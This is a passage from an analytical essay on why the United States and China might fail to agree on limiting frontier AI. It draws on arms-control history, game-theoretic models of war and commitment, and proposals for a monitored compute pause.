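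The reference point matters even to a consistent government when the outcome of racing is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to be cautious about gains but will often gamble to avoid a sure loss, and Lieshout takes this to be generally true of states too. Suppose a government that races has a one-in-four chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, while one that signs loses 15 for certain. If the government feels losses in proportion to their square root, signing feels like a loss of 3.9 and racing like an average loss of 2.5. It races, although its expected loss is 25 instead of 15. Suppose instead that it starts from the worst case and treats the 100 as already lost. Signing then saves 85, and racing has a three-in-four chance of saving 100. If it also values gains in proportion to their square root, signing is worth 9.2 and racing 7.5 on average, so it signs.

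It is unclear how far any of this applies to states. The 2.25 figure comes from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical gambles over money. A government decides through committees and advisers, who may correct or reinforce one person's bias. Its members may also disagree about the reference point, which no one can observe directly. Political scientists have found historical decisions that seem to fit. Some explain Jimmy Carter's risky 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, for example, as a gamble to recover from a loss, but as with the Suez intervention, the decision alone doesn't show that this was the motive. It seems reasonable to expect governments to resist giving up what they already have, but there is no good basis for estimating how strongly.

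### Fixed ratios

Negotiators can limit each side's relative losses by fixing a ratio between the sides. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships and other large warships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which reduced the threat to Japan's smaller fleet near home. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew Japan would settle for 60.

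The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. Navies turned to building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and it took another treaty, in 1930, to limit cruiser fleets. Japan, which had come to demand equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

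An AI treaty could fix a ratio for computing power, such as five million advanced chips for the United States and three million for China. Neither would gain on the other at first, but if the next American chips were twice as fast and China couldn't get them, the real ratio would become ten to three. The treaty would need to limit total processing power rather than the number of chips, and the two countries could still compete on software efficiency, as the navies did in cruisers. Computing power is also quicker to build than a battleship and easier to hide.

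Under a ratio that reflects today's gap, the follower has to accept being behind. Japan accepted this for a while because it got something else it valued, and China would presumably want something comparable, such as looser export controls or limits on the military use of AI in its region. The Japanese case also suggests that a later government may not be willing to stay behind, even if the one that signed was.

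### Technology in return for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 offered states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for giving up the chance to have the weapons. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a text that only banned the spread of weapons. Many other countries, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The superpowers revised the text from 1967, and the final version commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

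About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. One historian they discuss disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind, arguing that the United States was not committed to helping the states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that never joined. In the research they review, states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, while states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

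Stafford and Trager model a similar bargain for AI. In each round, a state can pay a fixed amount to do research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery may yield "transformative AI", which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later round. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing. The leader is thus sure to win, and the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. Accidents also become less common, because only one state is experimenting.

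In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of yielding transformative AI. The payoff per round is 1 for winning and −4 for losing. The bargain works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the payoff for losing is only −1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to share its discoveries. Under other assumptions, a very large gap can prevent a race by itself, for example when ordinary AI advances are worth so little that a distant follower gives up.

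The leader might pay the follower to stay out of the race, but its lead would then keep growing. Suppose the follower would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without prompting the follower to race again. A follower that is four behind would expect this, so it would resume the race while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying when the gap was three, and so on back to the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments can unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough that its threat to race is believable. They also find that in some other cases payments work and shared technology does not.

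These results depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody knows whether the United States and China are two discoveries apart or three. The model also ends when someone wins. It includes a fixed penalty for losing but leaves out the possibility that the winner would go on to take more.

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer China in such a bargain. A single large shipment would fit the model poorly, because the follower could take the chips and then resume the race. Regular deliveries of chips a generation or two old would fit better, because a follower that cheated would lose the later ones. The leader could instead let the follower use its AI models over the internet. The leader could then cut off access at any time, and a follower that had stopped doing its own research might be unable to respond. Stafford and Trager suggest releasing all of the leader's research up to a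 certain date, which would keep the gap constant. The American government would have to accept that China could use much of this research for military purposes, because the line between civilian and military AI is less clear than the line between a power reactor and a bomb.

### Paying the losers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how money can help bring reluctant countries into an agreement. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive substitutes. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to cover their additional costs. The fund began with a budget of $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined, as both did. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and its members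 have phased out nearly all the chemicals it originally covered.

Countries also joined because members restricted trade in the chemicals with those that refused, so staying out meant losing more trade as membership grew. Most importantly, companies had developed substitutes, so the fund only had to pay the difference in cost between an old refrigerator factory and a new one. A state that gives up the most advanced AI has no comparable substitute, so its loss is whatever it thinks it could have gained. For a leader that expects to dominate the world, that might be more than anyone could pay.

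Money might work better for narrower losses. A fund could compensate chipmakers for lost sales, or provide AI services to countries that agreed not to build frontier systems. Loss aversion would make compensation more expensive. If a government weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and saw the compensation as a separate gain, it would want 33.75 to make up for losing 15. It would be cheaper to design the limit so that the government lost less.

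### Losers without a seat at the table

Inside each country, an AI company may lose most of its expected profits under a limit, while the public loses some useful products but avoids some of the danger. If the company has more influence on the government than the public does, the government may refuse terms that would benefit the country as a whole.

*Political Bias and War*, by Jackson and Morelli, models this problem for decisions about war. It defines the *political bias* of a country's leader as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A bias of 1 means the leader faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. A leader who would keep most of the spoils has a bias above 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

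In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country that attacks therefore has an expected gain of 20 and an expected loss of 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with bias B counts the gain as 20B and attacks if B is above 1.5, unless the other country pays enough to prevent it. An unbiased opponent would pay up to 10, the average cost of a war. The table extends the example to other levels of bias.

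| Leader's bias | Smallest payment that prevents an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Peace |
| 2 | 5 | Peace, with a payment |
| 3 | 10 | Peace, with a payment |
| 4 | 12.5 | War |

Jackson and Morelli show that if both leaders are unbiased and can make binding promises, some payment will always prevent a war. With enough bias on either side, there may be no payment that both would accept. Similarly, in an AI race, a president who expects personal glory from winning, or an official with close ties to an AI company, may refuse terms that would leave the country better off.

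Citizens may still want a leader like this. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour, so its people gain from choosing someone more aggressive than themselves. But if both countries choose such leaders, they fight. Hawkish politicians, like Schelling's binding commitments, can thus improve a country's terms but carry the same danger.

Most countries have no place in negotiations between the United States and China, though they would share in any catastrophe. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares technology with a follower that might otherwise catch up, or whose accidents it fears. A country with no frontier AI programme poses neither problem, so it can probably expect little from such a deal. Under the NPT, the superpowers made promises largely to win over countries that were close to having a bomb, and countries that were nowhere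 near one also benefited. Smaller states might similarly do best by joining a bargain that a stronger state needs. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to gaps in what each gets when their capabilities differ greatly, so the leader would also have less reason to resent smaller states' gains.

Middle powers have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the chips and memory components that AI depends on. These countries' default option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty if it wins the AI race. Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence want them to form a coalition instead. Its members would stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside the agreement and refuse to buy AI services from them. If that failed, they would impose sanctions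 and eventually a full embargo.

Such a coalition would have to survive pressure on its individual members. Suppose it needs four members to succeed, and each member gains 10 from success and loses 6 from a superpower's retaliation. With exactly four members, each nets 4 by staying and nothing by leaving, so all four stay. If the superpower then offers one member a trade deal worth 5 if it leaves, that member accepts and the coalition collapses. A penalty of more than 1 for leaving would prevent this, but the superpower could raise its offer. With a fifth member, the coalition could survive one departure, but each member would also be tempted to leave and let the other four bear the retaliation.

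The loss from sanctions would also have to be greater than what a superpower expected to gain by racing instead of accepting the agreement. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the race was worth 65.6 to the leader and an equal agreement was worth 50, so a loss of 16 would be enough. If the leader valued winning at 1,000 instead of 100, the loss would have to be nearly 600.

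## Why an agreement both sides prefer can still fail

The United States and China could both prefer some agreement to a race and still end up racing. Fearon calls the same problem the central puzzle about war, since states that fight give up gains they could have shared. He rejects two common explanations. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting explains why they can fight, but not why they would accept the losses of war rather than make a deal. Nor is it enough that a government may expect to gain more from a war than it loses, because some settlement would still leave both sides better off than fighting.

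Fearon finds two explanations convincing: states hide information from each other, and they can't always commit to keeping a deal. He gives less weight to a third, that some stakes can't be divided. All three can apply to an AI race.

### When both sides expect to win

In the running example, both states agree that the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose instead that the leader puts its own chance at 80 per cent and the follower puts its own at 60. After subtracting the 20 that each loses by racing, the leader expects 60 and the follower expects 40. These add up to the whole 100, so no agreement can leave both better off by their own estimates. Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*. At least one state must be wrong, because their true chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

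How much optimism hurts the chances of an agreement depends on the states' attitudes to risk. In Forethought's model, the two powers compete for 10,000 units of resources. If both value resources logarithmically and each thinks it is 70 per cent likely to win, each needs only about 631 units to prefer an agreement, so many divisions would satisfy both. If they value resources linearly, each needs about 7,000 units and no division satisfies both. An agreement could then succeed only if it also prevented a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would leave both with nothing and an agreement would remove the danger, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 29 per cent for both to prefer an agreement.

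| How both states value resources | Units each needs if 70% confident | Confidence above which no deal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 631 | 92% |
| By square root | 4,942 | Just over 70% |
| Linearly | 7,000 | 50% |
| Linearly, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | 6,300 | 56% |
| Linearly, with a 30% risk of catastrophe | 4,900 | 71% |

These figures rest on assumed payoffs, but they show that two very cautious governments could be badly overconfident and still find terms.

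Fearon argues that two rational governments can both expect to win a war only if at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, because the same information should lead them to the same estimate. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But they couldn't use this knowledge to get better terms. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

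A government with a secret AI breakthrough would be in a similar position. Its rival might not believe an announcement without proof, but a demonstration could prompt the rival to move faster and perhaps show it which approach works.

Uncertainty can also make a state offer too little. Suppose the leader can make one final offer, and the follower's no-agreement value is either 20 or 35. An offer of 35 is sure to succeed and leaves the leader with 65. An offer of 20 leaves the leader with 80 if the follower accepts and 40 if it refuses. If the leader thinks the lower value is 70 per cent likely, the low offer is worth 68 on average, so the leader makes it and accepts a 30 per cent chance that the talks will fail.

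A follower that needs only 20 would also claim to need 35, so the claim alone is not convincing. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warnings had little effect. To be convincing, a state has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army. In an AI race, it might build enormous data centres to prove that it can keep competing, but that would also speed up the race.

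Fearon admits that hidden military strength may not be the main reason leaders disagree about who would win a war. He knows of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's tough bargaining that the rival was stronger than they had thought. They may instead disagree because they have trouble making sense of a complicated world. This seems the bigger problem for AI, because experts who read the same research disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and what it will be able to do. Even if two governments shared all their information, both could still expect to win.

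We also can't predict which talks will fail just by knowing that the sides have hidden information. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What rivals do when they learn more

Better information about a rival can make a technology race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models two states with different research capabilities. Each decides how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. In a highly *decisive* race, even a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory.

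When both states know each other's capabilities, two things can happen. If they turn out to be far apart, they compete less and can afford to be careful. If they turn out to be close, they cut corners on safety to get ahead. Take the extreme case in which the state with the better performance always wins. The leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is then

gap in capability / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is the fraction of the prize's value that a state loses if its rival wins safely, and a gap of 1 equals the speed a state would gain by abandoning all safety work. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 takes no risk at all. If the gap is 0.45, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and if it is 0.09, the risk is 90 per cent.

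Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows both sides' capabilities with one in which each knows only its own. The race with open information is safer unless it is highly decisive. If neither state knows even its own capability, the race is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states invest less in safety, since each is only partly responsible for the result.

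The paper illustrates these results with past races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model but don't test it, and many other things influenced both governments.

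The model does not include negotiation. If it did, learning that the race was close should make the states more willing to settle. In the extreme case, a leader with a gap of 0.45 can expect half the value of a safe victory, while one with a gap of 0.09 can expect only a tenth. But learning that the race is close also gives each state a reason to cut corners on safety before they reach an agreement. In a highly decisive race, exchanging information about capabilities may therefore be safer as part of an agreement than as a friendly gesture beforehand.

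### Promises that a stronger state won't keep

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. In the usual models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede enough to prevent a war. But as Britain learned more about Hitler in the late 1930s, it became less willing to make concessions to him. Powell focuses instead on cases where both sides understand each other perfectly, but one is about to become stronger.

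In a simple example, two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. One state is declining. It has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have only a 30 per cent chance in the next period. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2. If it fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The rising state makes the offers, and the most it can give up in this period is everything at stake, which is worth 1. In the next period, it will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights. The rising state would gladly promise slightly more than 0.2 in the next period, which would be enough to prevent the war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. If the declining state's chance of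 winning fell only to 50 per cent, it could expect 0.3 in the next period. Peace would then be worth up to 1.3 to it, enough to prevent the war.

This is the logic of *preventive war*, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its new strength to push into the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

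The result in the example depends partly on the rising state's bargaining power. Suppose the declining state made the offer in the second period, and war also reduced the rising state's payoff by 0.2. The rising state could expect 0.5 from fighting in that period, so the declining state could keep the other 0.5. Peace would be worth up to 1.5 to the declining state, and there would be no war.

Powell's more general condition holds whoever makes the offers. Bargaining must fail if power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. He applies it to states that bargain indefinitely and care almost as much about the future as about the present. If fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, they go to war when the declining state's chance of winning falls in one period by more than

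d / (1 − d).

| Share that fighting destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No fall is large enough |

A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what the United States and China are competing for, so in this model neither has a reason to start one. The model gives much more reason to worry about an attack that destroys little, such as sabotage of a data centre. However, it assumes that the winner of a fight gets everything, and sabotage would probably only delay the rival.

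Powell finds the same threshold in two related problems, one of which is the advantage of striking first. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes, no peaceful division is stable when attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of workable agreements.

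An agreement can also fail because it requires a concession that would make the rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Selling chips to a rival can also put it in a better position to demand more. According to Powell, a series of small concessions needn't lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. But a chip shipment that suddenly lets the follower build a much more powerful system might lead to war.

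An agreement can also fail because parties within a country cannot make credible commitments to each other. Suppose two states have even odds in a war over something worth 100, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. Both countries would be better off with any settlement that gives the first between 40 and 60. But in the first country, the governing party gets 90 per cent of the benefits while in office and 10 per cent when out of it. It is 90 per cent likely to stay in office after a victory but only 50 per cent likely after a settlement. The party would need a settlement of about 66 to prefer it to war, and the other state would refuse that. The problem would be solved if the party could trust the opposition to share the benefits after coming to power, but it has no reason to believe such a promise.

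Peace may also be too expensive to maintain. Powell cites a 1953 letter to Dulles in which Dwight Eisenhower did not doubt that deterrence would work, but worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. An AI agreement could create a similar burden if each side had to stay permanently ready to respond if the other broke the agreement.

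### How fast progress changes the problem

The models don't specify how long a period lasts. In practice, it is roughly the time a state needs to notice a change and negotiate a response. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes, a follower could tolerate its chance of winning falling by 40 percentage points over four years, at 10 points a year, but not in a single year. If AI systems start to do most AI research, several years of progress might happen between two rounds of talks. For reasons like these, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, considers commitment problems a more serious danger than hidden information in the period before one state develops superintelligence.

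Large shifts in power can result from a government's own decisions. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces a paper in which the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts usually follow from a decision to invest in new military capabilities. A rival may be able to deter that decision if it can see the investment in time. An AI project is an investment of this kind, and hiding one would make preventive attacks more likely, even against a state that had no secret project.

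*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But the paper also suggests they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's systems were clearly in an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

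Military power may also shift more slowly than AI progresses. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armed forces adapt to each other, which limits the advantage of being first. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would need factories, production methods and thousands of decisions about how to use it. That would spread the change over years and give a rival time to renegotiate. His point applies less to cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

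Higher stakes can push states towards a settlement, but only if they make fighting or racing more destructive. If the danger of an AI catastrophe raised the share that a conflict would destroy from 20 to 40 per cent, it would take a fall in power of 67 points, rather than 25, to cause a war. A larger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize became ten times as large and the damage stayed the same, fighting would destroy only 2 per cent of the stakes rather than 20, and a fall of just over 2 points could cause a war. AI plausibly raises both the danger and the prize, and a government that expects the larger prize but not the greater danger will be the hardest to reassure.

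A rising state can try to make its promises more believable. Fearon notes that it may even want to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to avoid an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive strategic advantage. If they were very confident that it would both gain such an advantage and abuse it, reassuring them would be hard and might take technical breakthroughs. The paper argues that adversaries would more realistically be uncertain, and that partial reassurance might then be enough to avert a preventive war. This seems right, since the declining state in the two-period example needed only a slightly better offer. But the uncertainty may not last if one state's lead becomes obvious.

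### Can two states share a decisive strategic advantage?

By definition, only one actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat a race for it as bargaining over how to divide it. But states could still divide what the advantage brings, such as resources or influence over how the technology develops.

Even if two powers racing to develop AI couldn't divide the prize, they could draw lots for all of it at the same odds as the race, which would save both of them the cost of racing. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which is better for both sides than an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way. But arbitration works only if the loser can't go to court anyway, and drawing lots would likewise work only if the loser couldn't go back to racing.

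The loser of an AI lottery could go back to racing. In the running example, a follower that lost the lottery could still expect 20 from racing. The winner might promise to give it 25 a year later, but by then the winner could have a decisive advantage and no reason to keep the promise. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another commitment problem.

Staged control, in which the two governments develop a powerful system together in small steps, may do better. Each would keep its own programme in reserve and move to the next step only if the other had kept its word. As with gradual concessions, this could work as long as each step changed the balance of power only slightly. It would fail if one step produced a sudden leap in capability, and the governments might not know beforehand which step would do so.

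The two governments could also require joint approval for every use of the finished system, so that neither could use it to dominate the other. This would remove the need to choose a winner, but only if neither could get around the controls. Katzke and Futerman warn that skilled state spies may be able to steal the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, despite strict security. A government that stole the weights and had enough chips could run its own copy without the other's approval.

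## What monitoring costs and how long a pause can hold

If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, each would need to discover a serious violation in time to respond, but would not need to be sure of catching every violation. American officials judged the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) by this standard before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991. START limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so a few hidden warheads would have made little difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that a 1989 assessment of how to verify the treaty separated the tasks of gathering information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically and having countermeasures ready in time.

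In an AI agreement, the violation to worry about is a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance that breaks the terms. The *response window* is the time a complying state has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. Monitoring helps only if it detects the breakout within that window.

Negotiators can lengthen the window by choosing what to limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the large radars that guide missile defences as well as the interceptor missiles, because such radars take years to build and satellites can see them. In 1983 the United States spotted an unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. An AI agreement would similarly do best to limit whatever takes longest to replace. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about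 four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, whereas a factory for advanced chips takes years to build.

### Two proposals for a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. The current text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That limit is less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model.

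Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so unmonitored chips would be of little use for large-scale training.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous consensus. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same computing thresholds but has a council of 15 states that decides most questions by majority. The two powers would probably find consensus easier to accept, since no majority could overrule them. But consensus weakens the council in a dispute between them. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to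 a suspect site, so the consensus rule, taken literally, would let either state block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the agreement commits both states to using.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released its own proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI companies keep developing better systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together, until the systems match the best human experts in 2035. Development then pauses until 2040 while AI systems and people work on making superintelligence safe. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without the agreement.

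MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Its draft says that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to that plan, warns instead that the deal would fall apart if it went on too long. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The contributor also expects better chips and algorithms eventually to put dangerous AI within reach of a university's computers, at which point no one could verify a ban.

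Plan A gives less detail than MIRI's draft about how the two governments would settle disagreements. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no decision procedures. Their absence would matter whenever the governments disagreed about how fast to raise the ceiling.

### What inspectors could assure

Inspectors would have to check that the data centres they know about follow the rules and that no other large ones exist. Tracking chips makes both jobs easier than they would be if inspectors could monitor only software, because few factories can make the chips that frontier AI needs.

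The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers have records of their customers. In *Introducing Plan A*, the project calculates that a state using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. According to a reply to critics in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. These estimates come from people who favour the plan, and no one has yet tried to count a rival's chips on this scale.

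It is harder to confirm what a known data centre is doing. Researchers who studied this in 2025 thought that security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and interviews and whistleblower programmes could eventually give states enough confidence. But engineers had not yet built or tested much of the equipment. *Introducing Plan A* says the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Until then, MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

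Limits on computing power also become less effective as training methods improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² operations, small enough to need no approval, could produce an AI as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so interviews and intelligence work could cover many of them. Inspectors would still be much less certain about what researchers are thinking than about where chips are.

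### The least monitoring and the most

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a game between two states, a leader and a follower, to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs and how much monitoring the states would pay for. Each state can pause or advance. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
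| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

All four payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

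This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both states advance. With monitoring, a state that breaks out gets 3.2 only if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out, it restarts its own programme and each gets 1.0. Let P be the chance of discovery within the response window. Breaking out is then worth

1.0P + 3.2(1 − P),

which is less than the 2.5 from complying as long as P is above about 32 per cent.

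Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that it would produce about a secret programme. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter a breakout, monitoring has to be at least

m = ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. This is far below near-certain detection.

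Monitoring reduces an agreement's value to each state by 27m. Before that reduction, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556. The agreement can deter cheating and remain acceptable to both only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader but would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. The follower slows as it gets closer because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and there are fewer left to pick up.

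Computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with its square root, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. Both countries' best systems stay as they were, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap in less time. In Powell's account of preventive war, one side becomes visibly stronger, whereas here the visible gap between the two countries does not change.

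| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each state of enough monitoring | Payoff left to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost each state more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. By month 24, a state that paid for enough monitoring would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get from a race.

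Gan's date isn't a forecast for Plan A's intended 60-month pause, because his example pauses much earlier in AI development, when systems have just automated machine learning engineering, and assumes that a secret programme can run at the follower's full speed. If inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of a country's chips and prevent their misuse, a secret programme would have only the remaining 1.5 per cent. In Gan's equations, a follower with that share of its computing power and no new chips would take about 33 months to catch up. This catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause because the hidden stock of chips would not grow. Whether a five-year pause is realistic may therefore depend mostly on whether inspectors can keep track of new chips.

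### What makes a pause last longer

The table shows how Gan's date moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would hold 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
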